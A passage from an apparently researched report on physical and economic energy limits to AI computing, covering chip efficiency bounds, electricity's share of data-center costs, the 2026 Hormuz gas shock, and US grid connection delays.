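of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 250 million times Landauer's limit. At 40 percent a year, closing that gap would take 57 years.

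But the comparison is misleading, because an arithmetic operation involves much more than erasing a bit. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes thousands of transistors, and each needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to work reliably, since thermal noise would otherwise flip it too often. The chip also uses energy to move the numbers to the multiplier and the result away from it.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to estimate a more realistic limit. CMOS is the technology behind practically all of today's chips. Their formula for the energy of one operation adds the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging wires:

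E = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch. C is the capacitance per meter of wire, L is the average length of the wires that carry a signal, W is the number of those wires, and V is the voltage.

The estimate starts with 4-bit arithmetic, the least demanding format now in use. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any step, so N, the number that switch, is at least 30. Real chips also need control circuits, which extends the range for N to 3,000. The other quantities are similarly uncertain; voltage, for example, ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Drawing values at random from all these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. If energy rises with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much as a 4-bit one, which reduces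 the estimate to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule.

That is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100, and Ho and colleagues put the plausible range at 50 to 1,000 times. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, conventional chips would take about 16 years to reach the limit, with a range of 12 to 21 years. Since the H100 dates from 2022, they would reach it around 2038, or somewhere between 2034 and 2043. Slower progress would delay the limit, but each year would add less computing power.

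Some of this room for improvement may be hard to use. Lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy lost in wires by a factor of 36, but low voltages bring back the leakage that ended Dennard scaling. The limit applies to operations per joule, however, and does not restrict how many joules developers can obtain. At the central estimate, the world's 2021 energy use would be enough for about 10³⁵ operations, some 10 billion times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023. Power supply and money are likely to matter more than transistor physics long before anyone trains a model with that much compute.

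### Moving data and using smaller numbers

On current chips, moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues list about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for a 16-bit operation, 600 femtojoules for sending a single bit across the chip, and about 5,000 for reading a bit from main memory. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory therefore takes as much energy as about 500 operations. Designers reduce the energy spent on moving data partly by using each fetched number many times and by putting memory closer to the processor.

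Shrinking transistors does less to reduce the energy used by wires. A millimeter of wire has about the same capacitance in each chip generation, while the total length of wire on a chip has grown to kilometers. In the MIRI interview *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, the researcher said that a simple logic gate may dissipate a million times kT, mainly because of the wires. Wider spacing between wires would reduce their capacitance, but it would also make the chip larger and its signals slower. Better insulating materials could reduce capacitance by a factor of about four at most.

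Using numbers with half as many bits roughly doubles a chip's speed and halves the data to be moved. AI developers have lowered precision from 32 bits to 8 and sometimes 4, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains are gone. According to Epoch AI's introduction to its hardware database, the raw speed of AI chips rose only about 20 percent a year, and the rest of the improvement came from lower precision and circuits designed for AI arithmetic. That figure is for speed per chip, not per watt, but it is a reason to expect slower efficiency gains in the 2030s.

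The large improvement from Blackwell to Rubin is evidence against this, because both figures are for 8-bit arithmetic. Designers evidently still have ways to save energy without using fewer bits per number. Data from one more chip generation would be useful.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. A gate that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum erases information, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so it can in principle use less energy than the limit.

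To benefit from reversible computing, engineers would also have to change how chips handle electric charge. An ordinary chip charges a wire quickly and then drains it, which turns nearly all the stored energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit charges the wire gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. The more slowly it does this, the less energy it loses. But a slower chip does less work per second, so reaching the same computing speed takes more chips. Reversible programs also need extra steps, and correcting errors still means erasing bits.

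Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) describes conventional logic as fast approaching its practical limits and presents adiabatic/reversible CMOS as a possible way past them. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware. It would be worthwhile only if electricity became expensive compared with chips, or if no more power were available at any price. Forecasts for the 2030s should probably give it little weight, but it is harder to rule out in forecasts for the second half of the century.

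### The 20-watt brain

The physicist Lawrence Krauss cited the brain's low energy consumption to argue that human-level AI is far away, though others have drawn the opposite conclusion from it. He estimated that a computer with the brain's storage and processing ability would need more than 10 trillion watts, about a trillion times the 10 watts he attributed to the brain. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of energy efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling.

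Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, replied in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. He calculated that Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second if each operation uses as much energy as it did on the average computer of the time. Most estimates of the brain's computing power are lower, with a median of about 10¹⁸ operations per second in one collection. The average was also a poor benchmark because it included many old machines, and graphics chips already did the same work with about a twenty-fifth of the energy.

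Later hardware makes the objection stronger. At the H100's efficiency, chips performing 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second need about 290 MW. Even with cooling and other overheads, that would fit within Colossus 2's power capacity. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, the chips need 700 kW. They need 14 kW at Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶, and only 7 W at Moravec's 10¹³, which is less than the brain itself uses. The answer depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing power, which is uncertain by a factor of tens of millions.

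Sandberg's more basic objection was that a machine need not use the same amount of energy as a person to do the same task. A computer can sort a thousand items almost instantly, while a person takes about an hour and uses far more energy, because people sort such a list in a slow and roundabout way. The brain's 20 watts are therefore evidence of what is possible, but as Yudkowsky also argued, they are a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

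The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency: Much More Than You Wanted To Know* that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. If so, hardware could not become much more efficient than the brain, and an AI that had reached human ability could not make itself vastly more efficient just by designing better chips. If the brain were instead a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could still improve a millionfold after matching it.

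How close the brain is to Landauer's limit depends on what counts as an operation. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg considered a detailed simulation that needs 1.2 million operations per second for each synapse, or connection between nerve cells. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would be within a factor of ten of the limit. He also considered a simple model in which each nerve signal loses about one bit. By that measure, the brain uses tens of billions of times the minimum energy. Neither calculation establishes how much computation intelligence requires.

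Cannell also claimed that the energy lost in chip wiring is nearly as low as it will ever be. The researcher Steven Byrnes disputed this in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, though he did not think the disagreement mattered directly for the risks of AI. Another critic calculated that an ordinary communication cable loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, whereas Cannell had given a lower bound of about 10. Cannell answered that cables can do this because they are much bigger than the wires on a chip. He said he regretted calling the bound fundamental, and allowed that exotic materials such as carbon nanotubes might beat it.

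For chip wires, the formula of Ho and colleagues suggests that the disagreement is largely about voltage. With today's capacitance, moving a bit one millimeter takes about 70 femtojoules at 0.6 volts and 2 femtojoules at 0.1 volts. Cannell's bound falls between these figures and corresponds to around 0.2 volts. Even if he is right about the energy per millimeter, designers can save energy by shortening the distance that data travels, for example by putting memory next to the processor. Cannell himself thinks that chips that combine memory and processing, as the brain does, will eventually replace current designs.

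His critics objected that developers have little reason to copy the brain's efficiency while energy is a small part of the cost of computing. Cannell agreed that the main obstacle to early human-level AI is knowledge, not energy, but argued that AI still has to compete with people on cost. He doubted that a system 10,000 times less efficient than the brain could do so. Such a system would draw 200 kilowatts. At 6 cents per kWh, a year's electricity would cost about $105,000, roughly the pay of a skilled worker, although the system could work around the clock.

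## What higher energy prices do to the cost of computing

The owner of an AI chip pays for it once and then pays for electricity for as long as it runs. Spreading the purchase over the chip's working life gives the yearly cost:

yearly cost = hardware price / life in years + power × hours per year × electricity price

A higher electricity price raises only the last term, so its effect on the total depends on electricity's share of the cost.

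### An H100 at different electricity prices

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that an Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000 and needed up to 1.7 kW, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. Data centers paid about 8.7 cents per kWh.

Suppose the chip lasts four years and runs at full power all the time. The hardware costs $30,000 / 4 = $7,500 a year, and the electricity costs

1.7 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.087 per kWh = about $1,300 a year

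Electricity is therefore about 15 percent of the $8,800 total. The price per kWh would have to rise almost sixfold, to about 50 cents, before the owner spent as much on electricity as on the chip.

Electricity's share of the cost depends on how long the owner keeps the chip. It falls to 11 percent if the owner replaces the chip after three years and rises to 21 percent if the owner keeps it for six. Chips rarely run at full power all year, so the 15 percent estimate is probably a little high.

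This calculation applies to someone deciding whether to buy a chip. An owner has already spent the $30,000, so it makes sense to keep the chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts the rent for an H100 at roughly $2 an hour. At 1.7 kW per chip, that rent would cover electricity at up to $1.18 per kWh, more than 13 times the 2024 price, if the owner has no other running costs. A price shock would therefore discourage companies from buying new chips long before it made them switch off the ones they have.

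### The cost of a whole data center

A data center also needs buildings, staff and a network, and its investors expect a return. Epoch AI has modeled these costs for a US data center with 1 GW of servers, all using Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips. The model charges 24 percent of the price of servers and networking each year, and 13 percent of the price of the buildings, instead of dividing the hardware price by its lifespan. Those percentages cover both the loss of value and the return to investors. The total comes to $8.5 billion a year.

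The model assumes that the servers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kWh. The electricity bill is then

1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh = about $590 million a year

or 7 percent of the total. Here is what higher prices do to both examples:

| Electricity price | One H100, per year | Increase | 1 GW data center, per year | Increase |
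|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $8,800 | | $8.5 billion | |
| Twice as high | $10,100 | 15% | $9.1 billion | 7% |
| Three times as high | $11,400 | 29% | $9.7 billion | 14% |
| Ten times as high | $20,500 | 133% | $13.8 billion | 63% |

If the price of electricity doubled or tripled, a few months of hardware progress at recent rates would offset the increase in the cost of computing. A tenfold rise in the price would be serious, but other uncertainties are about as large. For example, at the normal electricity price, Epoch AI's model gives a yearly cost of about $13 billion if the servers and networking last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

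Waiting for power can cost a data center's owner more than paying extra for it. *The Compute Coalition*, from the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that opening a 100 MW US data center a year late costs more than $500 million over the facility's life. Electricity for a data center of that size costs about $59 million a year on Epoch AI's assumptions. The delay therefore costs about as much as doubling the electricity bill for eight years.

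### Why electricity's share may grow

Electricity's share of the cost can rise even if its price stays the same. What matters is how much power a dollar's worth of hardware needs:

power per dollar = computing speed per dollar / computing speed per watt

If hardware gets cheaper faster than it gets more efficient, each dollar buys chips that need more power. In 2024, Epoch AI assumed that price-performance doubled every two years and energy efficiency every three. By 2030, a dollar would buy eight times as much computing speed, and each unit of speed would need a quarter of the power. A dollar's worth of chips would draw twice as much power as in 2024, so Epoch AI projected that the cost of powering a training run would rise from 20 percent of the cost of the chips to 40 percent.

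Those percentages are much higher than 7 percent because they cover more than the electricity bill. Epoch AI estimated what developers would spend if they paid for all the power stations they needed. For each H100, it included about $4,000 to build a gas-fired power station that captures its carbon dioxide and about $2,000 for electricity during a nine-month training run, which together equal 20 percent of the chip's $30,000 price. The estimate is probably too high, because it charges the whole power station to one set of chips, although the station would outlast several, and because it prices electricity at 17 cents per kWh, twice what it costs to run the plant. Without carbon capture, construction would cost about $1,500 per chip.

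More recent trends also suggest a slower rise. Price-performance is growing 49 percent a year and efficiency 40 percent, so power per dollar grows about 6 percent a year. If that continues, and the other costs of a data center fall along with hardware prices, electricity's share will rise from 7 percent in 2026 to about 9 percent in 2030. With the doubling times from 2024, it would reach about 11 percent.

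The difference becomes important over several decades. With those doubling times, electricity would cost as much as everything else combined in a little over 20 years, and doubling its price would then make computing 50 percent more expensive. If efficiency stopped improving while hardware still became twice as cheap every two years, electricity would reach that share of the cost in less than eight years. An energy price forecast therefore matters more for a milestone in the 2040s than for one in 2030.

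### The 2020 argument for an AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which progress in AI slows and investors lose interest. In 2020, the essay *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* predicted that another might come once chips could no longer become more efficient. Its argument starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and despite the essay's title, it does not assume that electricity will become more expensive.

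According to the essay, the transistors of 2020 used about 1,175 times the minimum possible energy each time they switched. Chipmakers could therefore cut the energy by another factor of about 1,000, and a calculation that took $1,000 of electricity in 2020 might one day take $1, but never less. At the existing pace, they would reach the limit in about 20 years, or in about ten if much of the energy goes to wires and other losses. The essay held that AI was improving mainly because developers kept using more computing. Once chips reached the limit, developers would need better algorithms instead, and progress would slow if those did not come quickly enough.

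The physical part of the argument has held up fairly well. Extrapolating Ho and colleagues' estimate at 40 percent a year puts conventional chips at their practical limit around 2038, within the essay's range of 2030 to 2040.

The link between that limit and an AI winter is weaker, as the essay's own example shows. It estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would cost $5 million at market prices, including $350,000 for electricity. That is 7 percent, the same share as in Epoch AI's 2026 data center. When energy is such a small part of the cost, developers can keep increasing their computing for a long time by spending more, even if each calculation takes as much energy as before.

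The essay predicted that efficient chips would allow training runs about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3's, and that larger runs would require new algorithms, an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or both. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 700,000 times as much as GPT-3, and draw 6 GW. At 8.7 cents per kWh, seven months of that power would cost about $2.7 billion. Buying the chips for a run of about that length would cost on the order of $100 billion, though the developer could reuse them. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected that total capital spending on AI might soon exceed $1 trillion a year, so projects of this size are no longer far-fetched.

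Readers of the essay raised other objections at the time. One replied that algorithms had been improving all along. Another cited an OpenAI study in which the computing needed to reach a given result in image recognition had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years, or a factor of about 1.7 per year. A third expected AI to use more power, since the sunlight reaching the United States carries at least 10,000 times as much power as the country's computers use.

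If efficiency gains ended but power kept growing at its current pace, computing speed at the largest data centers would grow about 2.3-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. That is still faster growth than Moore's law ever produced. An AI winter would be more likely if power stopped growing as well.

### Energy prices after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

A war in the Middle East tested these calculations in 2026. The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled into a liquid for shipping, used to pass through it. Most shipping through the strait stopped after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. LNG traffic fell by 92 percent between late 2025 and mid-2026 and reached zero in late August, according to Sassi's *Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz*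 (2026). Oil traffic fell by 77 percent, but the loss of gas mattered more for electricity because few power stations burn oil.

Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent by April and later went much higher. In mid-November, a million British thermal units of gas cost about $28 in Europe and $30 in Japan and South Korea but only about $3 in the United States, according to Energy News Beat's *Two Gas Markets This Winter*. The European price had eased a little by December 1, to €83 per megawatt-hour, but it had been only about €30 a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Gas price in the Netherlands falls to $91 per MWh*.

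American gas stayed cheap because the country's export terminals were already running near full capacity. PortNews' *Europe takes 77% of US LNG exports* reported that US exports of liquefied natural gas reached a record 12.06 million tonnes in November, with about 77 percent going to Europe. Foreign buyers could outbid one another for those cargoes, but they could not get more gas out of the country until new terminals opened. In October the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that the American benchmark gas price would average $3.48 in 2026, slightly less than in 2025.

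The effect on electricity prices depends on how each country sets them. In a competitive market, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the price for all of them. If that station burns gas, the power price follows the gas price. An efficient gas-fired plant turns roughly half the energy in its fuel into electricity, so it needed about 6.5 cents' worth of gas per kWh at the European prices of late 2025 and about 18 cents' worth at those of December 2026. The increase was smaller in hours when wind, nuclear or other plants set the price.

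Taiwan's government, by contrast, decides what customers pay. Taiwan got half its electricity from gas in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Business groups back Taipower, CPC subsidies; scholars dissent* (2026), so the shock sharply raised fuel costs for its state-owned utility, Taipower. Taipower paid NT$12.6 per cubic meter of gas before the price rises and NT$20.4 by August, 中評社's *電價將漲12%？* (2026) reported. It proposed raising electricity rates by 12.83 percent, according to UA.News' *Taipower forecasts fuel costs to rise by more than NT$160 billion*. 聯合新聞網's *AI 景氣熱…經濟部10月將調漲半導體、資料中心電價？* (2026) reported that it wanted to charge chipmakers and AI data centers 10 to 20 percent more. The economics ministry instead kept the existing rates through December and sought NT$71.1 billion (about $2.24 billion) in public money to cover the extra fuel costs, according to Liu's *Taiwan delays 2026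 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (2026).

In the United States, the EIA expected wholesale electricity to cost 11 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, with large differences between regions. It attributed the increase mainly to a severe winter storm and a hot summer.

### Chip production

Epoch AI predicted in April that even a closure lasting many more months would probably not interrupt the production of AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 8 percent of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, that cost about $3 billion, or less than 3 percent of TSMC's revenue. More than half of its revenue was operating profit, so Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production.

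TSMC could also pass on its higher electricity costs. In an example from Epoch AI, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000. If 3 percent of that $10,000 goes on electricity, doubling the electricity price adds $300 to Nvidia's cost per chip. Even if Nvidia passed the full $300 on to its customers, the chip's price would rise by less than 1 percent.

Chip factories also need helium to cool silicon wafers. The Gulf supplied about a third of the world's helium, so the world lost a larger share of its helium than of its LNG. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid hospitals, laboratories and other users, but it was less confident about helium than about energy.

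In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue was $46.72 billion, 41 percent more than a year earlier, and the company forecast $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion for the fourth quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 67.7 to 66.4 percent, which the company attributed mainly to starting up its newest manufacturing process. In South Korea, where much of the world's memory is made, Samsung forecast a third-quarter operating profit more than 780 percent above the previous year's, The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) reported. Revenue and profit can rise with prices as well as output, but growth this large would be surprising if factories had been short of power or helium.

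For TSMC, however, 2026 did not fully test the prediction. Gas prices rose further than in April, but Taiwan's government shielded the company from most of the increase. The cost formula can be used to estimate the effect of a larger rise in electricity rates. At the industrial rate of NT$4.27 per kWh that 中評社 gives, the electricity TSMC used in 2024 would cost about NT$27 billion a quarter, or 1.8 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If its consumption has grown by half since 2024, the share is 2.7 percent. A 20 percent increase in rates, the most that Taipower reportedly wanted, would then have cost TSMC around half a percent of its revenue, which it could easily have paid.

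The larger danger for Taiwan would have been running out of gas. Epoch AI thought the government would ration power to other businesses before cutting off chip factories, and that the United States might supply LNG because it depends on the chips too. TSMC set its records without needing either measure, so the events of 2026 provide little evidence of how a physical shortage would turn out.

### Existing and planned data centers

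Epoch AI thought higher energy prices posed little risk to US data centers and a moderate risk to those in Europe and in Asia outside the Gulf. It expected existing data centers to keep running everywhere, but thought a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could stop some new projects. Cloud companies have thinner margins than chipmakers, and some of the smaller ones were already in financial difficulty.

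European prices came close to that range. If gas-fired plants set the electricity price in every hour, the rise in gas prices added about 12 cents per kWh. A 1 GW data center like the one in Epoch AI's model uses 7.1 billion kWh a year, so it would pay about $830 million more a year, raising its total costs by 10 percent. This is an upper estimate, because other plants set the price some of the time and many large customers have long-term contracts. Steel, chemical and fertilizer producers were hurt more, since energy makes up much more of their costs. The Business Times' *Europe is beating Asia in fight for gas supply disrupted by war* reported that some European factories stopped work when power became too expensive.

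A company planning a data center has to consider energy prices over many years. Claudio Ribeiro, who heads LNG trading in Asia for the energy trader Vitol, expects buyers to keep paying extra for the risk of disruption, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026). If he is right, data centers that rely on imported gas will remain at some disadvantage after the strait reopens. Developers could build more in the United States, though they would compete for a limited number of sites with grid connections. Nvidia could also cut its prices to keep projects in Europe and Asia profitable.

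Total AI computing capacity worldwide kept growing despite the shock, rising 2.6-fold in a year according to figures from November. The EIA forecast that US electricity consumption would reach a record 4,306 billion kWh in 2026, largely because of AI data centers (CNA, *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*, 2026). But before the war, companies had already planned and financed most of the data centers that opened in 2026. If high prices led them to cancel projects in Europe or Asia, the effect on capacity would mostly appear in 2027 and later. Epoch AI's prediction about the United States looks right, but it is too early to judge its prediction about Europe and Asia.

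### Gulf money and interest rates

Energy shocks can also affect AI through investment. Epoch AI considered the loss of funding from the Gulf the most important direct effect of the war on AI. Investors there had reportedly invested or pledged up to $300 billion in AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in a leaked memo that the company could raise "easily $100B or more" in the Middle East. That money ultimately comes from oil and gas. Iran also attacked Amazon and Oracle data centers in the region and threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI that is planned to have more than 1 GW of capacity at first and 5 GW eventually.

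Still, the Gulf is a small part of the AI economy. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers. It put the Gulf's investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total spending approaching $1 trillion.

The war also cut some Gulf states' oil income by less than the fall in shipping suggests. According to the EIA, the United Arab Emirates lost about a fifth of its oil production between March and July and none in August or September. Saudi Arabia lost about a quarter between March and July. Both had pipelines that bypass the strait. The EIA also expected the average oil price to be 39 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025, which would roughly offset losses of that size. Kuwait lost more than half its production over the same months, and Qatar lost nearly all of its LNG exports. In March, the Emirates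 and Saudi Arabia said they did not plan to change their investment strategies.

Epoch AI had worried that losing Gulf money might affect the share offerings OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. But AP reported that in November, nine months into the war, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its base offering, the largest initial public offering on record.

Inflation works more slowly and could do more damage. Expensive fuel raises the price of transport and many goods, and American diesel averaged $6.29 a gallon in September. If inflation leads central banks to raise interest rates, AI companies pay more to borrow. They have become more exposed to higher rates. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company whose capital spending exceeds that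 cash has to borrow, sell shares or use its savings.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of building and equipping a data center at $44 billion per gigawatt of servers. An owner who borrows all of it and repays it evenly owes half that amount on average, so an extra percentage point of interest costs roughly $220 million a year, about the same as a 37 percent increase in the price of electricity. If an energy shock doubled electricity prices and raised interest rates by three percentage points, the higher interest would cost the owner slightly more than the higher electricity bill. Electricity prices might rise only in Europe and Asia, but higher interest rates could also hold back data centers in the United States, where gas stayed cheap.

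## How quickly new power can be supplied

### How much power developers will want

The largest AI training runs of early 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW each. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. The forecast rests on a simple relationship:

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

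A longer run spreads the same work over more days, so it needs fewer chips at once. With training compute growing 4-fold a year, run length 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, the power needed grows 2.27-fold a year, close to the historical rate of 2.2.

EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that, up to 2030, compute grows 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year, efficiency improves 33 to 52 percent a year, and training runs lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year. The higher efficiency rate includes a one-time doubling from a switch to 8-bit arithmetic. Random draws from these ranges gave power growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. The central estimate of 2.6-fold leads to roughly 10 GW by early 2030.

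The assumption about the length of training runs explains most of the acceleration. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a run longer than 14 or 15 months would fall behind one that started later with better chips and methods. Developers who release new models every few months will probably stop lengthening runs well before that point. But a developer who cannot lengthen a run might accept slower growth in compute instead of building a bigger cluster, and demand would then be closer to 4 GW than 16 GW. Epoch AI also did not model in detail whether anyone could supply so much power, so its forecast mainly describes how much power developers will want.

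The total is less certain. EPRI assumed that AI data centers had a capacity of 10 GW worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. Epoch AI later estimated about 30 GW for the last quarter of 2025. Growth during the year explains part of the difference, but EPRI's 2025 figure was probably also too low. If power capacity grows 1.9-fold a year from Epoch AI's estimate, the rate derived earlier from computing capacity and chip efficiency, it reaches about 57 GW at the end of 2026.

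If the United States accounts for half of that, it needs about 28 GW. This agrees with SemiAnalysis's 2024 forecast that American AI would need over 28 GW by 2026 (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*). The American share may be higher than half, since the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Even so, Ostrovsky estimates that AI used only a few percent of American electricity in mid-2026.

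### What developers have to wait for

Building a gigawatt-scale data center can take two years or less, Epoch AI (2025) found. Getting power to it often takes longer.

Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or large customer, it simulates the effect on the network at peak demand to work out which lines and substations need upgrades. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that plants that opened in 2025 had taken a median of five years from connection request to commercial operation. Data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, wait up to seven years for a connection, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck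 on U.S. AI Dominance* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Many of the projects in the queue will never be built. Joining costs little and operators take requests in order of arrival, so developers apply early and in several places at once. They have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies for the projects behind. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 gigawatts of requests from large customers, 68 percent of whom did not control the land they planned to build on. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* counts 1.84 terawatts of requests nationwide, more than all the country's power plants can produce. That total is a poor guide to future demand, but the queue still delays the serious projects.

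Equipment is the next delay. CSIS reported that manufacturers of large gas turbines were quoting delivery dates after 2028. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026), another SemiAnalysis study, reported that by September 2026 the first free delivery slots were after 2030. One buyer paid 16 percent more than the original price to take over someone else's place in the queue, or 46 percent more with all costs included. Smaller machines arrive sooner. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues gave delivery times of 12 to 36 months for small turbines and 15 to 24 months for gas engines.

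Transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines and the site, used to take 24 to 30 months to get and now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Transmission lines affect the supply of power to whole regions. Allianz estimates that the United States would have to build about 8,000 km of high-voltage line a year to meet projected demand, around ten times the current pace.

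A developer who generates power on site avoids some of these waits but needs an air permit, which can take a year or more even in fast states. A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year generally needs a full federal review. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant emitting 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kWh reaches that threshold at about 259 MW, so a gigawatt-scale plant will normally exceed it unless its owner accepts limits on operation or chooses cleaner equipment.

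Permitting and pipeline delays combined at Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The developer split the site's power supply into two plants and requested emission limits just under the 250-ton threshold for each. Regulators objected that nobody could enforce limits that close to it, and the public submitted about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit about 92 percent less nitrogen oxide, but in August the state's supreme court froze the new permit proceeding. The gas pipeline, due that month, had no approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027.

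xAI had a much easier time in Mississippi. It put the power plant for Colossus 2 just across the state line from the data center in Memphis, and Mississippi let it run "temporary" turbines for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant, although opponents are challenging the earlier exemption in federal court.

Local opposition can stop a project altogether. Latitude Media reports that officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho have turned to moratoriums on new data centers, and that opposition has delayed or blocked at least 16 projects worth $64 billion. At the cost per gigawatt of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, $64 billion would buy about 2 GW of data center capacity. AEP Ohio paused all new data center connections because its grid could not supply the added load. So far developers have often been able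 to build elsewhere, and CSIS lists 29 states where data center capacity is set to more than double.

Allianz and NYU DRI report that developers have delayed or cancelled about half of the 12 GW of American data centers planned for 2026. SemiAnalysis disputes this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity is Canceled*. A data center that opens three months late and one that opens three years late both count as delayed. An insurance executive told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60 percent of projects would miss their owners' target of one to two years, which is plausible because grid connections take five years. The power record for a single site still kept doubling every ten months, so the waits had not visibly slowed the largest projects by late 2026.

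### Electricity prices in the PJM region

PJM runs the largest American grid, which stretches from New Jersey to Chicago and includes Northern Virginia. It buys both electricity and capacity from power plants. Capacity is a promise to be available when demand peaks. The capacity bill for 2025 came to $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity prices in the region were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

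The region's independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that 76 percent increase to data centers. Some industry observers instead blame PJM's forecasts, because PJM buys capacity for the data centers it expects, which raises prices even if they never open. In Texas, where prices depend less on forecasts, data centers have also multiplied, but prices rose only about as much as the national average. Works in Progress puts much of the blame on the connection queue, and calculates that PJM's capacity bill would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects in the queue had been running.

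These explanations are compatible. Supply could not respond quickly, so even expected demand raised the price. However, the monitor's estimate covers one quarter in one region, so it provides little evidence about household bills across the country.

Household electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) lists several causes besides growing demand, including storm repairs, wildfire protection, fuel costs and the replacement of old equipment. After adjusting for inflation, prices fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025. Growing demand can lower prices where the grid has spare capacity, because more customers share its fixed costs. Allianz attributes an average price increase of 0.6 percent to data centers. At the most exposed utilities, where prices rose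 24.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, it attributes about 7.8 percentage points of that rise to them.

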